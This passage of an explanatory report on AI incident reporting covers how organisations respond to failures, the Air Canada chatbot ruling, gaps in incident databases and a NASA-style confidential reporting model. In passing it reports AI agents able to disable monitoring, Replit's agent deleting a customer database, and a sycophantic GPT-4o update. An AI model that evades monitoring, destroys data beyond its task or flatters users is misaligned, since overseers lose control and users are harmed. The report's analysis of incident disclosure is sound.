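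Openness can hurt the company that chooses it. The Associated Press reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosures, including its finding that agents inside the company could disable monitoring. The Code's assurance that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing doesn't bind a Californian court. Other companies may conclude that it's safer to publish less, or to let lawyers write a report that reveals as little as possible. Compulsory reporting would at least put competitors under the same obligation. Confidentiality like SB 53's makes candour less risky, but it also prevents customers from reading the reports.

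## How do organisations respond in practice, and do others learn from it?

Legally required incident reports go to authorities, so outsiders learn how companies respond to failures mainly from the companies themselves and the press. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied the press coverage, using one news article for each of 9,705 entries from three public collections of AI incidents. A language model, GPT-5-mini, listed the steps that people or organisations had reportedly taken after each incident. It found such steps in about seven in ten articles. It then classified 6,893 entries, giving each up to five labels.

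### What happens after an incident, according to the press

The labels extend a list from MIT, compiled from 13 frameworks for managing AI risk. That list covers measures a careful organisation would plan, such as audits, staged releases and monitoring. Popchanovska and colleagues added four categories for responses the list didn't treat separately, and added investigation as a new type within an existing category. The table shows how many entries include each response, as a range across the three collections.

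| Response | What it covers | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Legal action | Lawsuits, court orders, regulators' fines and orders | 33.5–44.6% |
| Restriction | Withdrawing, disabling or limiting a system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Financial measures | Compensation, settlements, removal from sale | 12.6–15.8% |
| Avoidance or denial | Rejecting responsibility, refusing to act, staying silent about a known harm | 3.3–4.4% |
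| Investigation | Looking for the causes of a particular incident | 30.1–42.8% |

The researchers added nine types of response, which make up 36.9% to 41.9% of the labels. These include investigation and staff training or support, which belong to the older categories. The four new categories alone make up about 21% to 29%.

The paper gives no overall share for technical repair, and a repaired server could count as "incident response and recovery" instead of as a technical measure. Subtracting the other categories leaves about 15% of labels for technical and governance measures combined. The true share of repairs is probably higher, because bug fixes, unlike lawsuits, are usually not public.

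The figure for investigation may also include inquiries by police and regulators, because GPT-5-mini received only the names of the response types, without definitions. Two people labelled 300 of the entries as a check, and the model's labels matched each person's more closely than the two people's labels matched each other. This shows that the labels are fairly consistent, but the check can't correct for what journalists left out.

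Organisations may also never carry out a measure they announce, or may not keep it in place. After errors in its AI-written articles, the news site CNET told staff in January that it would stop using AI to write them. By February it was reportedly preparing to start again. Using only the first article linked to each incident makes this problem worse, because that article often appears before any lasting repair. An article from March 2024 about New York City's chatbot, for example, couldn't have covered its shutdown almost two years later. The researchers also didn't trace whether the harm ended or the fault came back, so their data can't show which responses work.

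### Air Canada's defence of its chatbot

Denial is rare in these figures, partly because a company that stays silent seldom makes the news. Air Canada's case is unusually well documented because a customer took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares in November 2022, after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket date, but linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which ruled out discounts after the trip.

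Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied in time. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund. It argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website. In February 2024 it ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

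Situational Crisis Communication Theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Coombs, helps explain why companies take such positions. Under this theory, a company's response depends on how responsible people think it is. It can deny (reject the accusation or blame someone else), diminish (offer excuses or justifications) or rebuild (apologise and compensate). Air Canada tried all three when it blamed the chatbot, pointed out that the correct policy was one click away, and said it had offered a C$200 coupon.

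Denial is attractive because it protects a company's reputation without requiring it to pay or change anything. It may be especially tempting with AI, where a deployer can blame the model's provider, the provider can blame the deployer's setup, and both can blame the user's question.

Popchanovska and colleagues use the engineer Nancy Leveson's model of accidents to explain why denial delays repair. In that model, safety depends on information about problems reaching those who can order a correction, such as managers, regulators and courts. A company that denies a fault withholds this information, so the correction comes later and the fault harms more people. Denial can also slow the company's own engineers, because a repair is awkward to approve while the company's lawyers maintain that nothing is wrong.

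This mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured the delay. A company can also deny a fault while repairing it. In 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT after a data breach. OpenAI maintained that it complied with European privacy law, but it blocked the service in Italy and corrected several of the violations before reopening it that spring.

The postmortems that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2025 and 2026 were far more useful to others than Air Canada's response. Another company could learn from Anthropic's account of Claude Code to test what happens when a user returns after an hour. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so another airline could learn from the case that blaming the chatbot is a poor defence, but not how to prevent the same wrong answer. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Air Canada faced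 one customer with a small claim, while the AI companies faced many technically skilled users who were already publishing their own evidence.

### What the incident collections contain

Few companies publish a postmortem, so anyone studying AI failures more broadly has to rely on the three collections in Popchanovska and colleagues' study.

| Collection | How it gathers cases | What it includes | Entries in the study |
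|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone can submit a case, and editors review it | Alleged harms and near harms involving AI | 1,200 |
| AIAAIC Repository | Anyone can submit a case, and editors review it | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | 1,478 |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Groups news reports in near real time | Harms, and hazards that could plausibly lead to harm | 7,027 |

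The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the third collection. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) notes that submitting a case to either of the first two is voluntary and brings no reward. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably share many news sources, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), so an event that appears in both may rest on a single newspaper's account.

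The most serious gap is missing data on *exposure*, the number of times people used a system for each failure. Suppose one assistant has 50 recorded incidents in a billion conversations and another has five in ten million. The second fails ten times as often per conversation, but a buyer who saw only the incident counts would probably choose it.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, show how misleading a percentage can be without this information. Of the 487 records about AI agents in their registry, 38% involved real harm. But harm occurred in 87 of the 92 failures without an attacker, and in only two of the 199 vulnerabilities disclosed by researchers or vendors. If the registry had included twice as many disclosed vulnerabilities with the same rate of harm, the overall percentage would have fallen to 27% without any change in the agents' safety.

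The collections also lack much of what an engineer would need. A news article may name ChatGPT without identifying the model version, which can change several times a year. Causes are usually documented in the developer's internal records, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that outsiders can't analyse them while those records stay private. Evidence of repairs is also scarce. Kumar and colleagues have fields for the safeguards involved and the remedy, but left the results of safeguards out of their statistics because too few sources reported those results.

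Even so, a deployer can use these records to find gaps in its tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. An attacker triggers the failure in every test, so an agent that passes them all could still delete a customer's database during routine work, as Replit's agent did.

### Lawsuits, rivals and the benefit to others

Like California's attorney general, a California man has used OpenAI's own disclosures against it in court. He sued in June 2026, alleging that GPT-4o had reinforced his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) presents OpenAI's statement that the model's responses were "overly supportive but disingenuous" as an admission. OpenAI was describing the April 2025 update, but the man's crisis took place in March. A company's frank description of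 one version of a model can therefore be used as evidence about another. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also uses OpenAI's admission that it hadn't tested for sycophancy to argue that the company released the April update too early.

Silence might not have protected OpenAI, because the complaint relies mainly on the man's conversations and on what former employees and executives said about the company. Air Canada's denial didn't protect the airline. The tribunal mentioned the employee's admission, but based its decision on the chatbot's answer and the airline's failure to take reasonable care.

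The other common fear is that a postmortem will help competitors. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that companies may report too little to avoid exposing intellectual property. Anthropic's account of its 2025 faults did reveal details of its chips and of how its software picks words. But most deployers could check their own products with just the dates, the symptoms, the versions and share of requests affected, and any workaround. This information would reveal little about how the provider builds its models.

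Companies seldom mention specific incidents, even in documents where misleading statements can make them legally liable. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings with US securities regulators before and after each one. The companies reported 1.7% of the incidents in these filings. Another 1% led them to revise a risk warning to mention the product, technology or harm involved. These filings only have to cover risks that matter to investors, so leaving an incident out may be legal. A company might also have explained it elsewhere, for example in a blog post.

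There is some evidence that disclosure reduces harm. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. AI providers also narrowed gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made the gaps public. In both cases, however, publicity changed the behaviour of the organisations it exposed, so neither case shows that others learned from their mistakes.

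Publishing a failure lets other organisations check for it, but the cases in AI are discouraging about whether they do. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update without running a sycophancy test, years after Anthropic had developed one, and PocketOS lost its live data nine months after the Replit deletion made headlines.

Providers will probably publish too little about faults if the choice is left to them, because they take on the legal risk while their customers get most of the benefit. Suppose 1,000 companies use a model with a hidden fault and each spends ten hours tracking it down. A notice that takes half an hour to read would save them 9,500 hours in total. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked sharing information about incidents second in importance among AI security priorities, although some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services.

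### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation had a similar problem in the 1970s. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, an incident at United Airlines in October 1974 foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December, but United had shared information about it only within the company. In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports of mistakes and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others.

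The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation and punishes violations, so it expected that people wouldn't trust it with their confessions. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, explains that the FAA therefore asked NASA to run the system. Two analysts read each report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send an alert without names to whoever can fix it. They may phone the reporter for details, but then remove all identifying information and destroy the original report. NASA says the system has never exposed a reporter's identity.

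The FAA waives fines and licence suspensions for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or people with another violation in the previous five years. By the end of 2023, the reporting system had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. After an alert that year about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport that were confusing but had not caused an accident, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway.

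The separation of roles should apply to AI too. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that operators, regulators and investigators need to be independent of one another, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them. Reporting can be both compulsory and confidential. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points to EU aviation rules that require reporting but treat it non-punitively and remove identities, and suggests a similar approach for Article 73 of the AI Act. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the American system as a way to encourage reporting.

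Legal protection would be harder to copy. The FAA can promise a pilot that it won't impose its own penalties, but an AI regulator that made the same promise couldn't stop a company's customers from suing. A law could limit the use of incident reports in court, but injured people would still need to be able to prove their case with other evidence.

Anonymity is also difficult when only a few companies build the largest models. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends standard categories broad enough that many reports fall into each, but this removes the details that engineers need. For example, "an agent deleted data" hides the company's identity but would help the next company far less than "a token for managing web addresses could also delete storage", which anyone who had followed the PocketOS case would recognise. Confidential reporting may therefore suit deployers better than the largest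 providers, because thousands of companies run customer-service assistants and a report about one could come from almost any of them.

An AI version of the system could collect near misses and causes that never reach the press, but researchers would still need providers to disclose how many requests each version of a model handles to calculate failure rates. Kumar and colleagues note NASA's warning that its own reports can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen.
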